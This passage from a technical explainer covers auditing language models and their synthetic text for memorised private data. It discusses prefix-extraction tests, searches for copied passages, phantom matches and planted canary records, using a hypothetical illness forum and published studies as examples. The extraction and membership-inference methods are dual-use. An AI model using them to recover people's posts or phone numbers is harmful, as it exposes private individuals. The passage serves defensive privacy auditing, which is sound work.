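Suppose the forum's auditor has 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. A candidate that scores below four controls and above the rest has p = 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and passes. It would still pass with nine controls above it, where p is exactly 1%, but would fail with ten, where p is 1.1%. A candidate therefore has to score higher than the tenth-highest control to pass, and a tie fails.

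If the model never trained on a candidate, and the candidate is otherwise like the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of ranking in the top ten is therefore 10 in 1,000, or 1%, whatever the distribution of scores.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 999 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1%. With 99, a candidate has to beat every control to pass at the 1% level, and with 50 it cannot pass at that level.

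The 1% is also an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. Any particular set gives a cutoff that is somewhat too strict or too lenient. In the Wikipedia experiments of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, which used 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate would fall between 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of possible sets.

An auditor who tests many posts should expect some to exceed the cutoff only because their wording is predictable. Suppose 300 of 5,000 training posts (6%) exceed it, but about 1%, or 50 posts, would have done so even if the model had memorised nothing. Subtracting those 50 gives an estimate of 250 memorised posts. The test cannot identify which 50 to discount, though posts far above the cutoff are more likely to have been memorised than those just over it.

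The test's reliability depends on its controls. Unlike outsiders, the forum's operator can set aside a random sample of posts before fine-tuning. Some of these posts may still contain training text, such as a quoted message or a member's usual signature. If such a control scores highly, it raises the cutoff and can hide real memorisation. If the base model was pretrained on the forum's public pages, it may already have memorised some controls, and scoring the same posts with the base model can help to reveal this. Poorly matched controls, such as posts from a gardening forum, set the cutoff too low, so the test can falsely indicate memorisation.

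### Results for OLMo 2 on Wikipedia

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a continuation of 10 or 50 tokens.

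| Measure | 10-token continuation | 50-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the matches | about 24% | about 5% |
| Probability cutoff at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Estimated share memorised at that cutoff | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token continuations, about 24% of the apparent extractions are false positives, because predictability alone would produce that many. A study that tested only training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation.

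With 50 tokens, the problem nearly disappears. Only one control matched, and its text was older than the entry it came from, so the 5% figure is too high.

The last two rows use probabilities under top-40 sampling instead of greedy decoding. Many of the controls' short continuations were so predictable that a training passage needed a probability above 0.95 to stand out. For long continuations, a probability of about one in 100,000 was enough, because the model hardly ever gave an unseen passage a probability that high. Longer passages therefore produced fewer matches but revealed more memorisation.

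The experiment also shows that a few bad controls can make the estimate of memorisation much too low. The researchers found 12 controls that contained text from before the cutoff date. At the strictest possible setting, removing them raised the estimated share memorised from 0.44% to 3.06%.

### Memorised passages that nobody could extract

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data to show how unlikely a model can be to output a passage it has memorised. They paired each book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model's training data ends, and removed quotations of older text from the newer books. The highest-scoring passage left in each newer book set the cutoff for the older one. Because each comparison used a single control book and its overlapping passages, the cutoffs have no known false-positive rate.

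The cutoffs ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but practically nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*, although it had trained on all three.

A probability of 10⁻²¹ is strong evidence when comparable unseen prose never reaches it, but no attacker could exploit it by sampling. The chance of getting a passage with probability p at least once in n attempts is

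1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, or 3 × 10²¹ attempts here. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take almost seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that an attacker could extract word for word falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or 18.7% if near-copies count. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and someone could generate it within a realistic number of attempts. Beam search, an alternative to random sampling, recovered exact text covering a further 1.8% of the book that sampling would probably not have reached in 100,000 attempts.

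For the forum, the number of attempts depends on what the operator releases. If it shares the model, a recipient can try the opening of a known post as often as they like. If it releases only the 50,000 synthetic posts, the model has to produce the opening itself. Suppose the model begins one post in 10,000 with the first words of a member's story, and then has a 50% chance of completing the passage. The released posts would contain 2.5 copies on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. If the model produced the opening only once in a billion posts, the passage would almost certainly not appear, even with the same 50% chance of completion. The auditor can't distinguish these two cases with prefix tests alone, and so also needs the probability of the opening under the prompts that the operator will use.

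### What a negative result leaves open

If a post does not exceed the cutoff, the auditor has found no evidence that the model memorised it, but a different prompt might reveal some. For example, Wei and colleagues inserted chats with made-up usernames and then tried to link each username to the personal traits that its chats revealed. When they gave the model a username and ten sets of traits, it chose little better than at random. But when they gave it the traits and ten usernames, it was right up to 34% of the time for chats inserted 64 times, compared with 10% by chance.

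A model can also learn facts without learning any particular wording. Wei and colleagues trained models on differently worded versions of the same biographies and could still extract personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, an attacker who knew only the person's name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded versions than against the one trained on identical copies. A prefix test would miss a fact that the model states in a new sentence, even if the test allows five edits.

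Testing only a sample of posts can also miss memorised ones. If the model would reproduce 22 of the forum's 40,000 posts, a random sample of 5,000 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Scoring a post takes only one run through the model, so an operator can usually test the whole archive.

The findings on books and Wikipedia apply only partly to private posts. Popular books and encyclopedia entries exist in many copies across the web, and Wikipedia relies heavily on templates. In Cooper, Lemley and colleagues' held-out Wikipedia sample, one passage flagged as extractable described a Philippine provincial board in wording that also appears on about 80 other pages. Most forum posts have no such copies, which should make them harder to memorise in pretraining. But fine-tuning on a small archive, perhaps with several passes over the same posts, makes memorisation more likely.

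The closest evidence on private writing comes from the Enron emails. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models whose pretraining data included them. The 12-billion-parameter version reproduced 3.84% of 10,000 emails exactly under greedy decoding, and 7.80% were extractable when near-copies were counted. The test flagged none of 2,000 emails from a different collection. The rate is about four times that of a similarly sized OLMo 2 model on Wikipedia. However, Pythia's training data contained several copies of the Enron collection, which itself has many duplicates, so the result doesn't show how often a model would reproduce emails it saw once.

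Repetition doesn't make extraction inevitable either. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models in *Apertus* reproduced inserted book passages no better than unrelated text, even after 128 exposures and with prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens. Their developers had changed the training objective to prevent memorisation, so the result is weak evidence about a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

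Many private posts are too short to supply a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, and the most sensitive part may be a phone number of only a few tokens. Ordinary short continuations are poor controls for a phone number because they are much easier to guess, which sets the cutoff too high. It is better to compare the real number with random numbers in the same format, placed in the same sentence. If the real number scores higher than all 999 random alternatives, its p-value is 0.1%.

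## Searching synthetic text for copied passages and personal details

Prefix tests need the model's probabilities, which an auditor often cannot get. The operator may have rewritten the posts through a commercial service that returns only text, or a contractor may have delivered only the finished file. The auditor can still check for copied sentences by comparing the synthetic posts with the real ones, whatever method produced the synthetic posts.

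*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) describes a search of 3,137 synthetic case notes for text that also occurred in a collection of 63,142 real notes. The synthetic notes contained 210,039 different runs of ten tokens, and only 13 of these also occurred in the real notes. The count alone doesn't show whether the 13 are stock phrases or fragments of one client's history. A smaller set of 162 notes, which a model wrote without seeing real examples, had no matches. At the same rate, a set of that size would be expected to have fewer than one match, so finding none is little evidence that the two sets differ.

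Other checks use only the output. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), an automatic detector found personal details in 0.5% to 1.2% of synthetic texts, and the researchers did not assume that all of them belonged to real people in the source text. At the same rate, the detector would find a name, address or number in 250 to 600 of the forum's 50,000 synthetic posts, but the operator would not know how many of those details the model had copied from members.

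### Matches that occur by chance

In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell whether information in synthetic text came from a person's data. They define a disclosure as information that is rare in the source text and also appears in the synthetic text. A disclosure is a phantom if it would have been just as likely to appear without the person's data. For example, a model might make up a phone number that happens to match one in the source text.

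Phantoms have three possible causes. The model may have learnt a general pattern from other people's posts, such as a common area code, which makes it more likely to produce a real number. It may have learnt what phone numbers look like before it received any posts. Or its pretraining data may have included the forum's public pages, and it may have learnt the member's number from them. The auditor only needs to know how often phantoms occur, whatever their cause, and can measure this with real posts that the generator never received.

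The idea has a precedent in work on tables of data. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes a method for measuring how close synthetic records are to the training records and to held-out records. Under this method, synthetic records that are significantly closer to the training records are a sign of leakage. Amin and colleagues make the same comparison for specific pieces of text and add a statistical test.

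### The procedure

On the forum, the audit would go as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each member to decide whether their posts go into the training half or the held-out half.
2. Generate the synthetic posts from the training half only.
3. List the rare features of the whole archive, meaning details or passages that occur in only one member's posts.
4. Search the synthetic posts for each rare feature, and count the matches that belong to each half.
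5. Test whether the training half has more matches than the coin tosses can explain.

Amin and colleagues used three kinds of features. A Google tool flagged personal details such as names, account numbers and contact details. To find copied wording, they took every run of 11 to 20 words. To compare meaning, they used a model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They treated the 5% of texts least similar to their ten nearest neighbours as rare, and measured how close each of these came to any synthetic text.

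Tossing the coin for members rather than posts affects which phrases the search looks for. Suppose Ruth ends all 20 of her posts with the same 12-word motto. An auditor who counts posts would find the motto 20 times and not class it as rare. An auditor who counts members would search for it, because only one person uses it.

An operator who does not want to leave half the archive out of the synthetic posts can hold out a smaller group, but the method then needs more matches to reach a conclusion. With an even split, six matches from six different members can be enough if all six fall in the training half. With 90% of the members in the training group, the same test needs at least 150 matches.

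### Testing the count

If the generator learnt nothing from the training half, its output doesn't depend on how the coins fell. Each matched record then had the same chance p of being in the training half as any other record. Let ℓ be the number of rare features that appear in the synthetic text, and let dᵢ be the number of them that belong to record i. The test statistic T is the number of matches in the training half, and the auditor rejects "no learning" if T reaches

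cutoff = pℓ + √( ½ × Σ dᵢ² × ln(1/α) )

The first term is the number of matches expected by chance in the training half. The second is a margin that keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. Amin and colleagues used p = 0.5 and α = 5%, so ln(1/α) is about 3.

Two of their results show how it works. They had a model rewrite LinkedIn job adverts and found 121 personal details that each belonged to a single original advert. Of these, 116 came from the training half and 5 from the held-out half. If each match belongs to a different advert, Σ dᵢ² is also 121 and the cutoff is

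60.5 + √( ½ × 121 × 3 ) ≈ 74

The observed 116 is far above this, so the rewriting model must have carried over details from the adverts. For a collection of financial documents, the search found 31 matches, 17 in the training half and 14 in the held-out half. The 17 is below the cutoff of 15.5 + 6.8, or about 22. An auditor who had searched only the training half would have reported 17 leaks, although the documents the model never saw produced nearly as many matches.

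### Several matches in one record

The margin for chance is wider when one record has many matches, because all its matches go into the same half. If a single long post accounts for 400 matches, one coin toss determines which half gets all 400.

With comments from the *New York Times* website, this made the test useless. The search found 1,368 matching strings, 1,358 of them in the training half, but the test did not reject "no learning". The published result implies that Σ dᵢ² was about 586,000, which puts the cutoff at about 1,620. That is more than the total number of matches, so no split between the halves could have reached it. The 1,368 matches provided about as much evidence as three independent matches would have.

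One copied passage can produce many matches because the strings within it overlap. A copied run of 57 words contains 425 different strings of 11 to 20 words, and each counts as a match. An auditor could avoid much of this overcounting by merging overlapping strings into one passage before counting.

Amin and colleagues offer a second test that counts each record once. The auditor gives every record a score, such as its number of matching features or its similarity to the closest synthetic text, and predicts that records scoring above a threshold were in the training half. The auditor then compares the number of correct predictions with the number expected from coin tosses. This test, a form of membership inference, found leakage in the strings from the *New York Times* comments. As with the prefix test, the auditor should choose the threshold in advance.

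### From a count to a lower bound on ε

The same counts put a lower limit on the procedure's privacy loss, ε. If a record is equally likely beforehand to be in either half, differential privacy caps the probability that a matched record was in the training half at e^ε / (1 + e^ε). If the share of matches in the training half exceeds that cap, the procedure can't have satisfied that ε.

To allow for luck, the auditor subtracts the margin from T and divides by the number of matches. Call the result A. With an even split,

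ε ≥ ln( A / (1 − A) )

with 95% confidence. For the job adverts, A is (116 − 13.5) / 121, or about 0.85, so ε is at least 1.7. For the financial documents, A is only 0.33. Anything up to 0.5 is compatible with ε = 0, so the lower bound is zero.

A lower bound of zero means only that the search found no proof of privacy loss in the features it examined. It does not guarantee privacy. The true ε of the financial rewrites could be very large, since nothing in the rewriting procedure limits it.

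### Rewriting under orders to leave out personal details

Amin and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to rewrite each text without repeating exact sentences or including personal details. Besides the job adverts and newspaper comments, they used tweets and three collections of fictitious text. Finance contains financial documents, Panorama contains online writing by 9,674 invented people, and Panorama+ contains the same people's profiles.

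| Source text | Personal details: training / held-out | Strings: training / held-out | AUC by strings | AUC by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17 / 14 | 26,602 / 1,676 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* comments | none | 1,358 / 10 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Panorama | 37 / 2 | 8,293 / 69 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Panorama+ | 1 / 1 | 23 / 20 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Job adverts | 116 / 5 | 4,492 / 3,753 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
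| Tweets | none | 127 / 1 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The model did not always follow either instruction. It copied personal details from the job adverts and Panorama, and runs of at least 11 words from most of the collections.

No single search would have been enough. The newspaper comments and tweets contained very few unique personal details (35 and 68), so a search for these found nothing. However, when the attack compared texts by meaning, it distinguished training records from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.93 for the comments and 0.86 for the tweets. The corresponding lower bounds on ε were 5.3 and 5.0. Bounds this high require practically every record flagged by the attack to have come from the training half. String search was weak on the job adverts, where matching strings were spread fairly evenly over the two halves but personal details came almost entirely from the training half.

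High scores by meaning are expected for rewrites, because each one is supposed to keep the content of one original. One comment argued that FIFA would never cancel the titles of football clubs that drug cartels had owned. Its rewrite changed most of the wording but made the same argument and named the same clubs and drug lord. The attacker needs the original text to make this match, and the match doesn't reveal who wrote it. On the illness forum, though, a former partner with a screenshot of a deleted post could confirm that the operator had used it, and could read whatever else the rewrite kept.

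Panorama's low score by meaning may understate the risk. The researchers split the collection by record, and each invented person had about 40 records, so nearly every person must have had writing in both halves. A synthetic text based on one person's training records could then also resemble that person's held-out records, which would hide the difference the attack relies on.

### Ordinary and private fine-tuning

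For the three fictitious collections, Amin and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, on the training half and used it to generate 100,000 texts. They repeated this with differentially private training at ε = 10.

| Source text | Feature | Ordinary fine-tuning: training / held-out | Private fine-tuning: training / held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Personal details | 492 / 271 | 15 / 11 |
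| Finance | Strings | 11,942 / 8,549 | 7,269 / 6,424 |
| Panorama | Personal details | 39 / 16 | 1 / 2 |
| Panorama | Strings | 3,211 / 1,903 | 38 / 35 |
| Panorama+ | Personal details | 356 / 230 | 0 / 0 |
| Panorama+ | Strings | 322 / 342 | 0 / 0 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the test rejected "no learning" for personal details in all three collections, but phantoms were far more common than with rewriting. Of the 763 personal details that matched in Finance, 271 belonged to documents the model had never seen, so Amin and colleagues put the phantoms at over 35% of the matches. The real share is probably about twice that, because the 492 matches in the training half must include roughly as many chance matches as the held-out half. That leaves about 221 matches due to training on the documents, and the auditor can't tell which of the 492 these are.

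Individual records were harder to detect in fine-tuned output than in rewrites, with a highest AUC of 0.63, when comparing strings in Finance. A fine-tuned model blends what it learns from many records and tends to produce common patterns more readily than rare ones, so the comparison by meaning sometimes became more sensitive when the researchers included less unusual records. Limiting that comparison to the strangest 5% of posts would make sense for rewrites, but an auditor of fine-tuned output should include less unusual posts too.

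After private fine-tuning, the test did not reject the hypothesis of "no learning" for any collection, and all the lower bounds on ε were zero. Amin and colleagues conclude that the remaining matches are indistinguishable from phantoms. This is encouraging, especially since a guarantee of ε = 10 would in theory let an attacker be more than 99.99% certain.

Some of these results are weak evidence, however. Panorama had three matching personal details and Panorama+ had none, too few for the test to have rejected anything. Finance had 7,269 matching strings in the training half, 845 more than in the held-out half. If each match had come from a different document, the cutoff would have been about 6,990, and the training half would have exceeded it. But the matches were concentrated in fewer documents, which raised the cutoff to about 7,840. The excess may be due to chance, or to a leak concentrated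 in too few documents for this test to confirm.

### Comparison with planted records

Amin and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that uses canaries, artificial records that the auditor plants in the source data to see whether traces of them appear in the synthetic text. The earlier method used 500 planted canaries, another 500 as controls, and four extra models trained for reference. Amin and colleagues' method searches for real features instead, so it needs none of these, and the researchers report that it uses a fifth of the computation.

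On the rewritten texts, the canary method had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.53 for every collection, while the better of the two searches reached 0.65 to 0.93. On text from ordinary fine-tuning, string search did better for Finance (0.63 against 0.48) and slightly better for Panorama (0.53 against 0.50).

The canary method did better than the searches on Panorama+. After ordinary fine-tuning, its AUC was 0.56, which was statistically significant, while the searches had AUCs of 0.48 and 0.50. After private fine-tuning, its AUC was again a significant 0.56, while the searches found too few matches to calculate one. So private training did not remove every trace from the output, although a small trace is well within what ε = 10 permits. The canaries may have been easier to detect because Panorama+ was the smallest collection, and 500 canaries would have made up about a tenth of its training data.

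A search identifies the real details that appear in the synthetic text, whereas a canary score measures how far artificial records leave traces. An auditor who finds a member's phone number in the synthetic file can show it to the operator, who will know what is wrong without any statistics.

Neither method finds everything that the model has memorised. On Panorama, an attack that used the fine-tuned model's probabilities had an AUC of 0.62, higher than any attack that used only the text. The lower figures apply if the operator releases only the text.

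### Held-out posts that are not comparable

The test depends on assigning posts to the two halves by coin toss. If the operator skips this step and uses this year's posts as the held-out set, a change of subject, such as a new drug, can look like leakage. The same problem produced misleading results in membership tests that compared old text with new. Removing spam or duplicates from only one half can bias the result in a similar way.

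A search for features unique to one person misses quoted posts, because a post that another member quotes in a reply appears in both members' writing. The synthetic text could then repeat the post word for word without the search counting it as a match. Amin and colleagues also ran the test on features that several records share. These features were scarcer, so the results were less certain, but the auditor should run that search too on a forum where members often quote each other.

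### Posts that the model saw in pretraining

If the base model was pretrained on the forum's public pages, it may reproduce posts from both halves. Suppose the search finds 300 matches in the training half and 280 in the held-out half, all from different members. The cutoff for the training half is about 320, so the test doesn't reject "no learning".

The result correctly shows that the operator's use of the archive added little to what the model could already reproduce. But the file still contains the words or details of up to 580 members. The operator has to look at both the total and the excess in the training half, because the excess measures only what the operator's procedure added.

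### Leaks that a search does not find

String search misses paraphrase, and a comparison by meaning can miss a small detail in a long text. If a 200-word synthetic post about nausea contains one member's phone number, its embedding will reflect the topic of nausea much more than the number. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found this weakness in tables of data. The distance between a synthetic record and the closest real one failed to reveal leaks even when the synthetic record contained a value unique to one person, because the other values in the record outweighed it.

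Synthetic text can also leak information about an original post when no single synthetic post resembles it. To detect such leaks, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tune a new model on the synthetic text and check whether it gives higher probabilities to records from the original training data than to comparable records that were left out. They tested this method with canaries and found it much more sensitive than earlier attacks on synthetic text. An auditor who has split the archive could try the same comparison with real posts from the two halves.

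The choice of measure matters a great deal. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tried 32 ways of comparing a real record with the released text, and the best one changed from one setting to the next. One of their collections, social-media posts about the side effects of drugs, is very similar to the illness forum. After ordinary fine-tuning, the best measure had an AUC of 0.80 for the most unusual posts and identified 53% of those in the training data at a false-positive rate of 5%. An attacker who had only the target post and the released text did almost as well, with 0.79 and 46%.

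These figures are much higher than the 0.63 that Amin and colleagues found for fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues concentrated on unusual records and chose the best measure after seeing the results. An attack using measures chosen in advance still reached 0.76 to 0.79 on the three collections that leaked most, so hindsight was not the main reason for the difference.

With private training, their AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.65. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a remaining leak, but each setting had only about 50 tests with the target in the training data, and chance alone could give the best of 32 measures an AUC of around 0.6. They also report that a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage, and that these records differed in each release. If that holds, the operator can't identify the vulnerable members in advance from their posts, and has to repeat the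 audit for every new version of the file.

### Phantoms that still harm someone

A phantom match can harm the person it points to, even though it is not evidence of a leak. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, reports that Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight messages or calls from strangers between August and October 2026. Google's Gemini and, in one case, ChatGPT had given out his number as that of an online pharmacy, a restaurant and other businesses, and the effect on him was the same whether a model had memorised the number or made it up. One woman sent him her name, her photo and a question about an intimate medical treatment.

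On the forum, a synthetic post might describe a relapse and give a name and town that happen to match a real member in the held-out half. The statistical test counts this as a phantom, but the member's neighbours may believe it. So once the auditor has recorded the counts for the test, the operator should remove from the synthetic posts any personal details that match a member in either half. This would not have helped Fernando, whose phone number may not be in any archive the operator could search. To protect people like him, the operator has to replace every phone number in the synthetic posts, including those that match nobody on the forum.

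## Planting test records to measure leakage

A search for copied details finds only the kinds of detail that the auditor thought to look for, and it needs real posts that the generator never received. An auditor can get around both limits by planting canaries (artificial posts) in the archive before training. The operator can then use every real post, and the auditor can check for any trace of the canaries, however faint. On the forum, the test would go as follows:

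1. Produce 1,000 artificial posts, all by the same method.
2. Toss a coin for each. Heads go into the archive, and tails stay out as controls.
3. Fine-tune the model and generate the synthetic posts as usual.
4. Have an attack score all 1,000 canaries using the synthetic posts, without the results of the coin tosses.
5. Compare the scores with the coin tosses.

If the synthetic posts contain no trace of the canaries, the attack will do no better than chance and its AUC will be about 0.5. The auditor can also read the canaries, show them to colleagues and insert them several times without exposing any member.

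Researchers first used canaries to test models. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) adapted them for cases where an attacker sees only the synthetic text.

### Scoring a canary from synthetic text alone

Their first score uses pairs of neighbouring words. The attack counts how often each word follows each other word in the synthetic text, and estimates

P(word 2 | word 1) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of word 1 + V)

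where V is the number of different words in the synthetic text. Adding 1 prevents an unseen pair from reducing the whole result to zero. The score is the product of these probabilities over the canary.

Suppose a canary contains "second Thursday", and the synthetic posts use 20,000 different words and contain "second" 300 times. If "Thursday" never follows "second" in the posts, the estimated probability of that pair is 1/20,300. If it follows twice, the estimate is 3/20,300. One pair is weak evidence, but a 50-word canary has 49 pairs, and their estimates are multiplied together, so small differences can produce a large one.

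The second score is the canary's average similarity to its 25 nearest neighbours among the synthetic texts. Meeus and colleagues tried two measures of similarity, one based on shared words and one on embeddings.

Both scores need correcting for how predictable the canary is, so the researchers trained four reference models on the same real data and added each canary to the training data of exactly two of them. Each model then generated a synthetic dataset. The researchers divided the canary's score on the text under test by its average score on the four reference datasets. For example, if a canary scores 3, 2, 2 and 1 on the reference datasets, its average is 2, so a score of 6 on the text under test gives a corrected score of 3.

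This attacker knows the training procedure, the prompts, the sampling settings and the whole private dataset, except for which canaries are in it. That is a reasonable assumption for an auditor who wants to test the worst case, but an outsider with only the published file could not train such reference models.

### What Meeus and colleagues found

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, for one pass over each of three collections. SST-2 has 43,296 extracts from film reviews, AG News has 120,000 news articles, and the part of SNLI they used has 100,000 short texts for testing logical inference. They added about half of the 1,000 canaries to the training data, repeating each one 12 times.

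Some canaries were ordinary records from the same collection that the researchers had set aside. Others were strange texts with a perplexity of 250, which means that a model predicting them is on average as unsure as if it had to choose among 250 equally likely tokens. The AUCs were:

| Source text | Canaries | Attack on the model | Word pairs | Neighbours by shared words | Neighbours by meaning |
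|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| SST-2 | Strange | over 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| AG News | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| AG News | Strange | over 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SNLI | Strange | over 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The word-pair score did best throughout. The paper's headline AUCs match the table for SST-2 (0.74) and AG News (0.68), but its figure for SNLI is higher, at 0.77. (Its first version gave 0.71 for SST-2 and 0.66 for AG News.) The SNLI figure comes from strange canaries with a label of their own, and canaries with the collection's real labels reached only 0.72. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the word-pair attack caught 10.4% of the ordinary canaries in SST-2 and 5.0% in AG News, so it could identify few of them with confidence.

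An attacker with access to the model did much better than one with only the synthetic text. The researchers measured the gap by varying the number of copies of each canary. A canary that appeared 16 times was about as exposed through the synthetic text as one that appeared once or twice was through the model. Canaries therefore have to appear about 8 to 16 times as often to be equally exposed through the synthetic text, so keeping the model private gives real protection.

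The trace in the synthetic text involved hardly any copying. In one experiment with 16 copies of each canary, an average of 29.6 of a canary's 49 word pairs appeared in the synthetic text when the model had trained on that canary, compared with 28.0 when it hadn't. For runs of eight words, the average was 0.1 in both cases, so a search for copied runs of at least 11 words would have found almost nothing.

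The canary that the attack detected most confidently was a partial exception. Both it and the text under test contained the phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row, while none of the reference datasets did. The longest match still covered only 52 of the canary's 296 characters.

The word-pair attack also improved when the researchers generated more synthetic text, up to eight times as many records as the original data. The forum's operator would therefore probably reveal more by publishing 320,000 synthetic posts than by publishing 40,000.

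### Why the strangest canaries leave the faintest traces

Strange canaries were easy to detect through the model but harder through the synthetic text. When Meeus and colleagues made the canaries even stranger, the attack on the model kept improving, while the word-pair attack on the synthetic text improved at first and then became no better than guessing.

Training changes a model most where its predictions were worst, so an unusual canary strongly affects the parameters. But the generator starts from an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a positive film review, and is very unlikely to produce the canary's first words, without which it won't go on to reproduce the rest from memory.

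The researchers' solution was to combine an ordinary opening with an improbable ending. The generator often produces similar openings by itself, and training has raised the probability of the odd continuation. They tested this on 50-word canaries that appeared 16 times, keeping the overall perplexity at 31 and changing only the length of the ordinary opening:

| Ordinary opening | SST-2: AUC | SST-2: caught at 1% false positives | AG News: AUC | AG News: caught at 1% false positives |
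|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 8.1% | 0.69 | 8.9% |
| 10 words | 0.72 | 5.7% | 0.65 | 5.3% |
| 20 words | 0.73 | 6.9% | 0.72 | 6.9% |
| 30 words | 0.76 | 6.9% | 0.71 | 5.5% |
| Whole canary | 0.74 | 10.1% | 0.68 | 3.9% |

The explanation for the mixed design is convincing, but the measured gain is small. A mixed canary had the highest AUC in both collections by only about 0.02, and with some 500 canaries on each side, chance alone can move an AUC by 0.03. At a false-positive rate of 1%, mixed canaries never came first.

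### A canary for the forum

A mixed canary for the illness forum might look like this:

> Has anyone else had trouble sleeping since they started on the new tablets? I've been on them for about three weeks and my doctor says it should settle, but the night nurse in Oslo swapped my blue ones for liquorice and now every second Thursday tastes faintly of bells.

The first 30 words could open hundreds of real posts. The last 20 are grammatical, but nobody would predict them. The attack can work even if the generator never repeats the sentence, as long as "liquorice" or "second Thursday" appears slightly more often in the synthetic posts than it otherwise would.

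Meeus and colleagues took their openings from real records. The forum's auditor should have a general-purpose model write them instead, because an opening taken from a member's post could end up in the published file. The endings shouldn't contain real drug names or doses, because fragments of them may reach patients who read the synthetic posts.

### Training a second model on the synthetic text

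Mitchell and colleagues changed both the canaries and the attack. They had a model write the canaries at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 2, for example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 change to 0.75 and 0.25. As T increases, the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary become closer to equal.

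The researchers prompted Google's Gemma 3 12B for internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000. At a temperature of 0.8, it produced a believable message about a delayed propane delivery. At a temperature of 2, an email began normally and then turned into fragments in several languages. The researchers could create these canaries without access to the private emails, knowing only their general format.

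For each type of canary, 3,000 went into a training set of about 466,000 Enron emails and 3,000 stayed out. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on the emails and generated 100,000 synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of Gemma on the synthetic emails for five passes and scored each canary c by

score = log P_second model(c) − log P_original Gemma(c)

This is the same kind of comparison as in user inference. A canary can slightly raise the probability of related words and topics across thousands of synthetic emails, even if none of its word pairs appear in them. Training a second model adds these small effects together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a link to "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences, even when the text is unrelated to those preferences.

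The next table gives the share of planted canaries that each attack caught at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would catch 1%.

| Canaries | Copies of each | Word pairs | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written at T = 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Real opening, improbable ending | 10 | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Real emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Written at T = 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
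| Written at T = 0.8 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% |

The word-pair attack did much worse here than in the study by Meeus and colleagues, partly because it ran without reference models. The second model had no reference datasets either. With ten copies, it caught about 20 times as many of the T = 2 canaries, but with three copies it was only slightly better than guessing.

When given the first 50 tokens of a canary, the second model could also complete the last ten in some cases, most successfully for canaries written at T = 0.8. So someone who has the published text and the beginning of a post may be able to recover its ending, at least if the post occurred many times in the training data.

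Anyone who copies the method should train the second model on the synthetic text alone. The paper's pseudocode includes the planted canaries in that training data, which would make the test circular. But the paper's main text describes training on synthetic data only, and the reported number of training steps matches five passes over exactly 100,000 emails.

### How many canaries, copies and reference models

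The number of canaries limits what the auditor can prove. With 500 controls, a false-positive rate of 1% is based on only five false positives. The number of canaries also caps the lower bound on ε. If an attack makes 50 guesses about which canaries were included and all are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 2.8. With 500 correct guesses, the bound is 5.1.

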